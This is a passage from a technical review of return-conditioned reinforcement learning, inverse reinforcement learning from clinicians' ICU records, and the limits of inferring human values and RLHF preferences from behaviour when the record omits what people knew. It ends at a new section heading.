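During training, a return of 10 is evidence that the gamble won. The model treats a 10 typed in by a user the same way, although that number reflects only what the user wants. This is the same error as in the prize-or-frog problem, with a chosen target return in place of a chosen action.

Gambling would be correct if only a return of 10 had value, since nothing else can produce it. But the user wants a high average return and has asked for a particular return instead.

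### Reading a goal from a result

Labeling training examples by their results treats every result as if the person had aimed for it. Someone who gambled and lost becomes an example of how to earn 0, so a model asked to earn 0 will gamble every time. Inferring people's goals from their results also risks mistaking luck for choice.

A better inference starts from what the person could expect when choosing. If someone knows the odds and still gambles, a return of 10 must be worth at least five times as much to them as a return of 5, counting 0 as worthless. This holds whether they win or lose, so the outcome gives no further information about their preferences.

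A single win can't show whether the demonstrator was informed or lucky, but a run of results can. If their gambles win 60% of the time, they probably have private information, and 10 then only has to be worth 1.67 times as much as 5 to justify the gamble.

### Separating choices from chance

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, work out which requests a model can reliably fulfil. With unlimited data, a model that remembers the whole episode can do so exactly when

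P(next state | history, action) = P(next state | history, action, target reached).

Knowing that an episode reached the target must not help predict how the environment responded. A return of 10 fails this condition, because it reveals that the gamble won.

Their method, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with an average over similar episodes:

1. A network sorts the episodes into groups. Its training favours groups that help to predict actions and penalises groups that help a second network to predict the next state.
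2. Another network estimates the average return of each group.
3. The policy learns to predict actions from the state and the group's average.

In the example, the groups would be the safe episodes, labelled 5, and the gambles, labelled 2. A request for 5 would produce the safe action.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three tasks. In the first, the learner chooses between a safe action that always gives a reward of 1 and two gambles, one of which gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. In the second, the learner plays Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes fails to defend the right-hand column, and half the recorded games come from a player that uses only that column. The third is a short version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The table gives each method's best average score, out of a maximum of 1. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a standard method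 that estimates the value of each action.

| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The gambling and 2048 results support the theory. CQL also solves the gambling task, since it averages over wins and losses. In 2048, twenty times as much data did not improve the return-conditioned model. The Connect Four baseline is less certain. The paper's text gives the best return-conditioned score as about 0.2, close to the 0.24 it reports for a simpler network but far from the 0.80 in its main table. ESPER also needs a decent model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings.

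*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) found an error in an early version of the theory, which allowed policies without memory. Suppose an agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and one group contains the episodes where they matched. A policy without memory learns from that group to make each choice at random, so its choices match only half the time, even though nothing in the environment is random. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem to require memory.

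Dichotomy of control replaces the requested return with a learned summary z of what happens later in the episode, under two constraints:

I(rₜ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

I(sₜ₊₁; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable tells us about another. The summary can therefore contain information about future choices but not about future luck. A second network estimates the average return V(z) for each summary z. To act, the program samples many values of z and uses the one with the highest estimate, so nobody has to pick a target. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's average return equals V(z) if the constraints hold, the networks fit perfectly, and the rewards and transitions in the record match those the policy will meet.

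One test has two slot-machine arms. In one version, the better arm wins 90% of the time but makes up 10% of the recorded choices, while the other wins 10% of the time and makes up 90%. Each arm therefore accounts for half the recorded wins, so a model asked for a win picks each arm half the time and wins 50% of its games. Asking for a loss, the only other possible request, gives a lower win rate. Dichotomy of control came close to the best possible rate of 90%.

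In FrozenLake, a game on slippery ice, the decision transformer did about as well as dichotomy of control when 30% of the recorded actions were random. When 70% were random, it did little better than cloning, while dichotomy of control still did reasonably well.

### How little chance is little enough

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give three conditions under which return-conditioning comes close to the best policy. The requested return must occur often enough in the record, the environment must be nearly deterministic, and the target must fall by exactly the reward received at each step. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

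requested return − average return earned ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²,

where ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual result, α is the share of episodes that achieve the requested return, and H is the number of steps.

A small ε isn't enough if α is also small, because departures from the usual result have to be rare compared with how often the record achieves the target. Suppose the safe action gives a reward of 0.99, while a gamble gives 1 one time in a hundred and otherwise 0. The environment is almost deterministic, yet a model conditioned on a reward of 1 always gambles and averages 0.01.

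In a deterministic environment, conditioning on the best achievable return gives an optimal policy, provided the data contain that return. But this may take a huge amount of data. In one such environment with H steps, learning to prefer the better first action takes about 10^(H/2) episodes, or ten billion when H is 20. The method also can't generally join the good first half of one episode to the good second half of another, as methods based on the Bellman equation can.

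Upside-down reinforcement learning usually repeats the process. The model acts on various requests, training relabels the new episodes with what they achieved, and the model learns from them. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, show that repetition need not lead to the best policy. In their example, the agent must reach place 0 or place 1, each requested half the time, and the matching action works with probability 0.6. The best policy always takes the matching action and succeeds 60% of the time. After one round of training, the model takes it only 60% of the time, so it succeeds in

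0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of episodes. It stays there however many rounds follow, even if it started with the best policy.

Schmidhuber had recommended this procedure only for deterministic environments and suggested using expected returns elsewhere, but later implementations applied it more widely. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) partly justify the wider use by proving that behaviour is near-optimal when the environment is close enough to deterministic. They measure success by the chance of fulfilling the request. Gambling for a return of 1 is optimal by that measure in the example with the 0.99 payment, so the two results don't conflict.

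### Why copying successes can still help

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, asks what the method optimises if it doesn't find the best policy. Let π₀ be the policy that produced the record, and let each episode either succeed or fail. Copying the actions from successful episodes gives the exact solution to this problem:

maximise over π: first-order gain in success rate over π₀

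subject to: average χ²(π, π₀) ≤ average action-influence

The first-order gain is the benefit of the new choices in the states π₀ visits, ignoring any change in which states come up. The averages in the constraint run over states in successful episodes. The χ² divergence measures how far the policy moves:

χ²(π, π₀) = Σₐ π₀(a) × (π(a)/π₀(a) − 1)²

Action-influence is the variance of the success rate across the actions π₀ takes, divided by the square of the average success rate. Russo proves that the relative gain from the new choice of action, the χ² change in policy and the action-influence are equal in every state. None of them can be negative, so exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, though it may barely raise it. With two arms that win 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

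The guarantee is about success, however success is defined. To apply it to average returns, Russo scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each episode a success with probability equal to its scaled return. For example, a return of 5 out of a possible 10 counts as a success half the time. The table applies several definitions of success to the earlier gamble.

| What counts as success | Share of safe choices | Average return |
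|---|---|---|
| No selection (a plain clone) | 50% | 3.5 |
| A return of 10 | 0% | 2 |
| A return of at least 5 | 83% | 4.5 |
| Any return, with probability return/10 | 71% | 4.14 |

Requiring a return of 10 doubles the chance of getting 10, from 10% to 20%, but that isn't what the user wanted. A threshold of 5 does better than the faithful labels because it separates the actions more sharply and still favours the right one. Russo finds the same pattern in a simulation with 100 arms, where moderately high thresholds beat faithful labels, while very high ones favour volatile arms and reduce the average return.

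This accounts for most of the earlier failures. In the slot-machine test, the recorded policy won only 18% of the time, so a model that wins 50% has improved greatly but is still far below 90%. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) identifies a different cause for the fall from 60% to 52%. Relabelling first mixes episodes that pursued different goals, then reweights their actions by how well they achieve the requested one. In the example with two places, mixing lowers the success rate from 60% to 50%, and reweighting raises it only to 52%.

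The size of the policy change is a useful diagnostic because researchers can calculate it without running the new policy. A tiny change means a tiny gain, but a large change helps only if success is defined correctly. For example, requiring a return of 10 changes the policy completely and cuts the average return by 43%.

### When the method is safe

Return-conditioning is safest when actions have fixed results and the requested return appears often in the record. Asking for the highest return ever seen is unsafe. Actions in text generation have fixed results, as Russo notes, because adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text. Fine-tuning a language model on its own successful answers is therefore reasonable, as long as the test for success measures what the user wants. When chance matters, faithful labels guarantee that the average won't fall, and ESPER or dichotomy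 of control may find a better policy.

All these methods also assume that the record shows what the actions would do for the learner. Suppose the demonstrator has a reliable tip and gambles only when the gamble will win. It gambles in 20% of episodes and averages a reward of 6. In the record the gamble always yields 10, so luck appears to play no part. Faithful success conditioning would raise the share of gambles to a third, and a learner without the tip would then average 4, compared with 4.4 for a plain clone. ESPER and dichotomy of control would label the gamble 10, choose it every time and average only 2.

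Both methods remove luck that the demonstrator couldn't foresee, but they can't detect when it could foresee that the gamble would win. A short trial with randomly chosen actions would reveal this, because the gamble would then win only one time in five.

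## Inferring treatment objectives from clinicians' records

Hospitals can rarely randomize treatments just to learn what their doctors were acting on, so researchers who want to infer clinicians' goals usually work from existing records. They most often use MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, both from one hospital in Boston. Benac and colleagues cite studies of sepsis, low blood pressure and ventilation as typical analyses in which missing information could lead to wrong conclusions.

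### One analysis from start to finish

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* studied how clinicians treated low blood pressure in 16,502 adults in intensive care. An intensivist asked about the goals of treatment might mention raising the pressure but forget keeping the dose low enough to be safe. IRL might recover both goals from the doses.

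An analyst first has to define the decision and when it is made. In this study, clinicians choose how much fluid and how much vasopressor to give in each half hour, with five levels of each. Averaged data can include readings taken after the choice. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 55 for ten minutes, a clinician starts a vasopressor, and the pressure is 70 for the next twenty minutes. The average is 65. An analyst who pairs that average with the dose will think the clinician was responding to a pressure of 65, not 55. Longer averaging windows make this error worse.

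The next step is to compare what the clinicians could see with what the dataset contains. The table gives some possibilities for low blood pressure.

| What the clinician may have known | What the dataset contains | What IRL might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure was falling fast | A half-hour average | A preference for high pressure |
| The patient had cold, mottled skin | Nothing | A liking for high doses |
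| The family had agreed to limit treatment | Nothing | Indifference to low pressure |
| A lab result had not arrived yet | The result, at the time of the blood sample | Indifference to the result |

Even when researchers and clinicians both have data on a variable, they may define it differently. For example, they may use different cutoffs for high blood pressure or classify a patient's race differently (Venkataramani, Manski and Mullahy, 2025, *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification*).

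The analyst then chooses a model of behaviour. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez used a method that, like GAIL, compares real histories with simulated ones, but also produces a reward. They had no simulator of patients, so they took each next state from similar patients who had received the same dose. If patients on high doses looked worse at the bedside, this substitution would make high doses seem less effective than they are. The reward might then have to overvalue blood pressure to explain why clinicians gave high doses.

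To keep it readable, the reward was based on five variables (blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate), each with a low, medium and high range. Of the 243 possible combinations, about 73 had a reward that mattered. Low blood pressure, low urine output and a high heart rate got low rewards, while normal to high blood pressure and good urine output got high ones.

Finally, the analyst tests the result. On new patients, treatments chosen using the readable reward matched the clinicians' exact choice 64.4% of the time, compared with 71.1% for a more flexible reward and 73.7% for the clone the method started from. A practising intensivist agreed with the rewards at both extremes. He was less convinced by some in the middle, where the model sometimes gave more weight to creatinine than to blood pressure, although these treatments do little for creatinine. The order of the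 middle rewards also changed between runs.

The intensivist's agreement is reassuring about extreme values, but it's a weak test for the effects of missing information, because almost any method would find that clinicians dislike very low blood pressure. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that clinicians use factors outside the data and that the record mixes decisions by many people. A stronger test would be to hide a recorded variable that clinicians are known to use and see how much the inferred reward changes.

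### Ventilators, antibiotics and brain scans

*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) examines when clinicians took patients off a ventilator and how much of the sedative propofol they gave. The researchers wrote a seven-part reward based on a hospital's guidelines and used IRL to infer each part's weight from 707 admissions. The largest weights were 0.28 for time on the ventilator and 0.26 for keeping vital signs in a safe range. Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors prioritize these two factors.

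However, the inferred weights matched 53.9% of the doctors' choices and equal weights on all seven parts matched 53.5%, so the data barely favour the inferred weights. The meaning of the largest weight is also unclear, because the paper describes it as a penalty for staying on the ventilator but its printed formula adds it as a reward.

The model matched 99.7% of the ventilator settings, but a rule that always repeated the last setting might do as well. The test patients had about 1,065 ten-minute steps each, so if a patient's ventilator went on or off three times, the rule would also be right 99.7% of the time.

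An earlier attempt with a different IRL method failed to converge, which Yu and colleagues attribute to influences such as patients' personal situations and shortages of intensive-care beds. Such private information could also explain the final weights. A doctor who takes a patient off the ventilator early because someone else needs the bed will look like a doctor who dislikes long ventilation. The study also left out patients who died in hospital, so it selected its demonstrations partly by outcome.

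Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, instead describe clinicians by the effects they seem to want. Their reward for giving treatment a after history h is

R(h, a) = w · E[Y(a) | h],

where Y(a) lists what the patient's measurements would be after the treatment, and w gives the weight of each measurement. In simulations with known weights, the method recovered them better than the alternatives did. Applied to antibiotic decisions for 6,631 intensive-care patients, it gave the largest weight to temperature, followed by white blood cell count, and matched 83.4% of the clinicians' choices.

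The method assumes that no hidden factor affects both the treatment and the measurements. Suppose doctors give antibiotics to patients who look sicker, and this makes the drug's effect on temperature seem half as large as it is across all patients. The fitted weight on temperature would then be about twice as large relative to the other weights. The weight on temperature can also be misread. Fever is a sign of infection, so doctors may prescribe antibiotics because of a fever without caring much about the fever itself. Someone who took the inferred reward literally might be satisfied with a drug that lowered the temperature without treating the infection.

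A model of the clinician's beliefs can distinguish signs from goals. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023) applied such a model to MRI scans for 1,737 people in a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. The model represents the clinician's belief as a probability for each of three conditions (normal, mildly impaired and demented), updates it after each visit, and relates it to the chance of ordering a scan. It doesn't assume that the clinician updates correctly. In a simulation where doctors overestimated how reliable a test was, the method correctly found that they declared a patient healthy at about 90% confidence. A method that assumed accurate beliefs estimated about 70%.

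In the real data, 6.5% of patients seemed to get a late diagnosis, and 19% of the scans may have been unnecessary. All nine clinicians in a small survey preferred the belief histories to raw data, and seven preferred the model's decision boundaries to a reward function. But the model scored only 0.60 at telling visits with a scan from visits without one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It used two test results, so it couldn't account for patients refusing scans or relatives reporting new symptoms. The Alzheimer's study also schedules many scans by protocol, so clinicians may not have made some of the choices.

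### Removing decisions that look wrong

Several studies try to filter out clinicians' mistakes before inferring a goal. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward to the records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. They then discarded the half of the patient histories that departed furthest from the consensus and refitted the reward.

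This could go badly wrong in the earlier hospital example, where a quarter of the patients get treatment A because of low blood pressure that nobody recorded. The first fit would favour B. Pruning half the records would then remove every patient on A, which are the cases where doctors used their private information, and the second fit would use only records in which doctors chose B.

Bovenzi and colleagues found no link between pruning and death in hospital (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). They note that death is only one outcome and patients start out in different conditions. Still, the result gives little reason to think the discarded treatment was worse.

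Newer methods are more selective, but they share this difficulty. *Smart Imitator* sorts clinicians' policies into three levels of quality before inferring a reward. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) weights individual decisions. Most decisions concern stable patients for whom any reasonable treatment would do, so it concentrates on the few critical ones, including those where expert and non-expert clinicians choose differently. Focusing on these differences makes sense if the experts reason better from the same information, but they may also be noticing things the record leaves out.

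*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) infers the goal of treatment from doctors' discharge summaries. A language model used the summaries to score each patient's course from 1 (a rapid, possibly preventable death) to 5 (a good recovery). The researchers then fitted a reward that ranked 25,370 intensive-care stays in roughly the same order as the scores. Policies trained on this reward were associated with faster recovery from shock and more days without organ support, with mortality similar to that of policies trained on survival.

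The summaries are a promising source for inferring treatment objectives because they contain judgements that a table of vital signs lacks. But the fitted reward still depends only on 48 recorded variables and the treatment. If doctors give more vasopressor to patients who look worse in ways these variables don't capture, those patients will tend to get worse summaries, and the reward may wrongly penalize the drug.

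### Signs that clinicians know more than the record

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, studied laboratory tests for about 670,000 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 tests, just knowing that a doctor had ordered the test helped predict survival. For 118 of the 174 tests where they could compare timing with results, the timing of the test predicted three-year survival better than its result did.

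A likely reason is that doctors order a test at three in the morning when something worries them, whereas a morning test may be routine. The dataset may include a normal result but not what worried the doctor. Some analysts already use clues like timing. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, for instance, include whether each measurement is new as an input to their model. But timing also reflects staffing and hospital routines, and even when it indicates worry, it doesn't show the cause. A good prediction of survival also doesn't prove that the doctors used the same information to choose a treatment.

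Alur and colleagues tested this more directly and found that emergency physicians' admission decisions contained useful information beyond a standard risk score. Together, these results make it hard to defend the assumption that a few dozen recorded variables contain everything a clinician used.

### Signs of real mistakes

Not every odd decision has a good hidden reason. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied which patients emergency physicians tested for a heart attack. They trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk, then looked at what happened when the physicians' choices disagreed with its predictions.

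Many of the high-risk patients whom physicians did not test went on to have serious heart problems or die. These patients should have done well if physicians had skipped the tests because they knew the patients were safe. The low-risk patients whom physicians did test rarely benefited, but if physicians had tested them because they had noticed something alarming, the tests should have found more disease than the algorithm predicted. A general preference for or against testing can't easily explain both errors. Like Rambachan's judges, the physicians seem to have ranked some cases in the wrong order.

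An untested patient who died might have died even with a test, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared shifts. Some emergency teams test more than others, and patients don't choose which team is on duty. High-risk patients did better when they arrived during a shift that tested more, which is good evidence that at least some of the missing tests would have helped.

The physicians also gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. Standard IRL would interpret this mistaken belief as a goal and infer that physicians place a special value on testing people with chest pain.

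Differences in skill can also look like differences in goals. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists looking for pneumonia on chest X-rays. In a made-up example, two radiologists each see 1,000 similar patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia.

| | Pneumonia, diagnosed | Pneumonia, missed | Healthy, diagnosed | Healthy, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
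| Radiologist 1 | 90 | 10 | 30 | 870 |
| Radiologist 2 | 80 | 20 | 170 | 730 |

Radiologist 1 diagnoses pneumonia in 120 patients and Radiologist 2 in 250, but both could be following the same rule, which is to diagnose it whenever its probability is above 10%. Of the patients Radiologist 1 diagnosed, 75% had pneumonia, as did 1.1% of those Radiologist 1 cleared. For Radiologist 2, the figures were 32% and 2.7%. Radiologist 2 is worse at telling which patients have pneumonia, and so has to diagnose more of them to be safe. An analyst who saw only the total number of diagnoses would probably conclude that Radiologist 2 is more afraid of missing a case.

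If Radiologist 2 were as skilled as Radiologist 1 and only more cautious, the extra diagnoses would have left Radiologist 2 with no more than 10 missed cases. In the real data, radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that skill explains 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions.

### Separating information, skill and goals

Both studies rely on a way of assigning cases that gives different clinicians similar patients, and on a follow-up outcome that shows whether a decision was right. Most clinical IRL lacks both. Without such assignment, a doctor who prescribes more may just have sicker patients.

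With records of both treatment decisions and outcomes, an analyst can partly distinguish caution, skill and mistaken beliefs. A more cautious clinician should treat more patients and miss fewer who need treatment, while a less skilled one will miss more at the same rate of treatment. A clinician with mistaken beliefs will treat some low-risk groups ahead of higher-risk ones. Extra information and greater skill are harder to separate because they have the same effect on outcomes. A radiologist who phones the ward for the patient's history may look more skilled than a colleague who doesn't. A researcher could test whether skill or information explains the difference by giving both radiologists the same images and history.

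Intensive care is a harder case. Bovenzi and colleagues note that patients may not reach clinicians at random, and teams often share decisions. The treatment also changes the outcome. Reading an X-ray doesn't affect whether the patient had pneumonia that day, but a vasopressor changes the blood pressure the analyst would use to judge whether the patient needed it. Comparing shifts or hospitals might help if they treat similar patients and differ only in how readily they use the drug.

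### Describing practice and recommending treatment

Many uses of clinical records don't require inferring the clinicians' goal. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts by estimating how often clinicians choose each treatment in each recorded situation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, look for situations in which clinicians make very different choices. A hospital could show its staff these situations and ask what they had noticed. An inferred reward is useful in a similar way, because clinicians can confirm or correct it.

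Training a treatment policy on the inferred reward is a much more demanding use of it. The reward and the predicted effects of each treatment both have to be right, and the policy has to do well without information the clinicians had. Its errors are also likely to fall in the cases where that information mattered. A policy that agrees with clinicians two thirds of the time can only help or harm in the remaining third, which includes those cases. Matching more of the clinicians' choices doesn't show that the reward is right, because a reward can predict most routine decisions and still be wrong about the few that affect survival.

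An AI system already in use can collect better evidence. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes learning from cases where clinicians override an AI system's advice, and contrasts this with earlier work on sepsis that treated departures from a learned policy as clinicians' errors. An override may reflect either information missing from the records or a mistake. If the hospital also asked for a reason with each override and tracked what happened to the patients, it could learn which variables its records lack and which overrides were mistakes.

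### What to report

A sound report of an analysis like these states:

- which decision it covers, who made it and when, and whether the selection of patients depended on their outcomes;
- what the clinicians could see that the dataset lacks, and how the researchers found out;
- what the model assumes about clinicians' beliefs, their mistakes and the effects of treatment;
- how well the inferred goal predicts choices for new patients, compared with a clone, a rule that repeats the last action, and a simple reward such as equal weights;
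- which other goals fit about as well;
- which missing variable could overturn the main conclusion, and whether anyone has checked for it;
- whether the result is meant to describe practice or to guide treatment.

The study of low blood pressure perhaps shows that clinicians' doses are broadly consistent with wanting higher blood pressure and urine output. A model given this goal reproduces 64% of their choices in new patients, compared with 74% for a model trained to copy those choices directly. The choices it misses could reflect bedside information, error or a reward that is too simple. The inferred reward shouldn't be used to set doses until someone finds out which.

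## Whether hidden information defeats learning human values from behaviour

Some researchers hope to learn what people value in general, not just what clinicians want for their patients, so that AI systems can pursue it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. The machines would start out uncertain about those preferences, and human behaviour would be their ultimate source of information.

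Steinhardt and Evans consider IRL a promising way to do this but describe several ways it could fail. Records of behaviour are plentiful, and they mention Facebook's logs, YouTube videos and history books. The simplest version of the proposal is passive: collect as many records as possible and find the values that best predict what people did. The objection to it has three premises:

1. People act on beliefs and circumstances that the record omits.
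2. Training a model to predict actions doesn't correct its mistakes about what the record omits.
3. The values that best explain an action depend on those beliefs and circumstances.

If all three are true, the inferred values can be wrong no matter how much behaviour is recorded, just as data from more patients never corrected the reversed ranking of the hospital's two treatments.

### Closed cafés and dull days

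In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone travels to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk. In another, someone takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. What this implies about their preferences depends on whether they believe the drug works, picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects.

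In a third example, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that correctly represents the goal could predict all of them, but if a minor error makes it wrong on two days, it scores 98%.

Scoring the models by probability doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the wrong model gives the action on each boring day a probability of 99% and the action on the final day 1%. Its total loss, the sum of −log of these probabilities, is 5.6. The model that accounts for the goal does worse if it gives each day's action a probability below about 94.5%. Records of a million similar people wouldn't change the comparison, because both losses would grow in proportion. Yet the wrong model would fail badly if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because it would predict that the person would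 carry on with the boring task.

Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to reply that the details of how someone works show what they are working towards, but they point to a warning from language modelling. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet models built on trees predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a simple sequence.

Online records make long-term goals especially hard to see. They may show a student reading course notes and Wikipedia most days, but not the student passing the exam or getting an internship afterwards. People who rarely use a computer leave hardly any record. Many datasets also contain brief snapshots of different people instead of following the same person over time. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points between two polls of different people, 2% of voters may have switched to the candidate, or 6% may have switched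 to them and 4% away.

The 99-day example and the café example support the second premise to different degrees. In the 99-day example, the true explanation predicts behaviour better, but by so little that a small error elsewhere can outweigh the difference. In the café example, a record of one trip may not favour the true explanation at all, because "wanted a drink and didn't know" and "wanted a walk" both predict the trip.

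### How small errors become large ones

A learner needs a behavioural model, which is a rule f that gives the policy a person with reward R would follow. Suppose people actually follow a different rule, g. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask when the learner still gets nearly the right reward. Apart from some technical conditions, they call f robust to this mistake, within a margin ε, if

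f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies distance(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.

R₂ is the true reward and R₁ is the inferred one. The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

Skalse and Abate prove that for any continuous model, including the logit models common in IRL, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can produce a distance between the inferred and true rewards as close to 1 as you like. This is because opposite preferences can lead to almost identical policies. For example, if someone values one action 0.01 more than another, a logit model predicts that they will choose it 50.25% of the time. If they value it 0.01 less, the model predicts 49.75%.

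The worst cases therefore involve people who hardly care which action they take. Requiring the reward function to have some minimum size doesn't rule out these cases, because a reward can be large without affecting any choice.

Small errors in the discount rate can also be serious. Suppose someone can go straight to work or stop at a café on the way. If we change any reward function by adding 0.9x for entering the café and subtracting x for leaving it, the changes cancel at a discount of 0.9, so a learner that assumes 0.9 can't tell which x is right. But if the person's discount is 0.91, the changes lower the value of the stop by 0.91x − 0.9x, which is 10 when x is 1,000. Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest error in the discount rate, or in the model of what actions lead to, rules out any guarantee of a distance below 0.5.

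Ruling out such strange rewards might help, but only if the true reward isn't one of them. These are also worst-case results, in which one bad pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee, so they don't show that typical errors are large. Some mistakes do no harm. For example, a logit learner can be completely wrong about how careful people are and still rank policies correctly.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They identify assumptions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of human behaviour. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack.

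These theorems apply only indirectly to missing information. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the state is fully observed and leaves partial observability to future work. But the definition of robustness still makes sense if g describes how people's actions look in an incomplete record. In the two-treatment hospital, g gives the same policy whether A is worth 1 or 10, so the inferred reward can't be close to the true reward in both cases. This failure doesn't depend on a carefully constructed worst case. Hidden confounders can also distort a learner's estimate of the effects of actions, which is one of the errors that Skalse and Abate find IRL can't safely tolerate.

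A learner also can't get a better behavioural model from the record of people's behaviour alone. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring the simplest combination of rewards and behavioural model isn't enough to recover both from one dataset.

### Which answer do you prefer?

AI developers collect another record of behaviour when they ask people to choose between two answers from a language model. They use these choices to train a reward model, which then guides the language model's training. The usual assumption is

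P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where x is the prompt, y and y′ are the answers, and σ turns the difference in reward into a probability.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the prompt and the two answers as a treatment and the choice as its outcome. They list conditions that are sufficient to predict what people would choose if someone else picked the texts:

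- The recorded choice is the one that person would make when shown those texts.
- Nothing unrecorded affects both which texts people see and which answers they prefer.
- Every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

No dataset comes close to covering every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace the last condition with two others. A limited set of features, such as truthfulness and length, must capture everything about the texts that affects preferences, and every combination of those features must have some chance of appearing. The data then determine the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, but not the reward of either answer.

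When users write their own prompts, their expertise or goals can affect both what they ask and which answers they choose. For example, medical experts ask more specialised questions and may prefer answers full of jargon. Suppose 90% of experts prefer such answers but only 20% of other users do, and experts write 90% of the specialised prompts. Then 83% of the choices on those prompts would favour jargon. A model trained on these choices would poorly serve a worried patient who asked the same question.

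In their first experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar created preferences that gave truthfulness a weight of 1/4 and following instructions a weight of 3/4. They varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data, then tested the reward models on pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy on these pairs was 64.5% when the training correlation was 0, 59.7% when it was 0.6 and 57.8% when it was 0.9. Accuracy on pairs like those in training fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%.

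The drop occurs because only pairs in which the two qualities conflict show how people weigh one against the other, and these pairs become rarer as the correlation rises. If the differences in quality follow a normal distribution, such pairs make up half the data at a correlation of 0, about 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63.

The second experiment tests confounding by varying how often the type of prompt matches the simulated user's goal. Some users judge answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The simplest reward model receives the goal as an extra input. The adversarial one has a separate output for each goal, and its training discourages it from using clues about the type of prompt. The table gives accuracy on new examples.

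| Training prompts that match the user's goal | Matching tests, simplest model | Matching tests, adversarial model | Mismatched tests, simplest model | Mismatched tests, adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 66.3% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 67.6% | 58.4% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 68.4% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

When every training prompt matched the user's goal, both models were only slightly better than chance on mismatched tests. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would see the adversarial model score 68.4% and miss the problem. The models were told each user's goal, which a real dataset would usually omit. However, another model generated the labels for mismatched examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy would drop on real people's choices.

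Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that better model designs help but can't replace better data. They recommend assigning prompts at random across a representative group of people and showing pairs of answers that differ in a single feature. They also recommend asking people for the reasons behind their choices, especially where the model's estimates of which features matter are most uncertain. Their results support varying the combinations of prompts and goals, but they didn't test whether collecting reasons helps.

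Random assignment can also leave people judging answers on subjects they know little about. Someone with no medical training, for example, may be unable to tell which of two answers about chemotherapy is true. Their choice would avoid this confounding but reflect less knowledge than an expert's.

### Recording more, or asking

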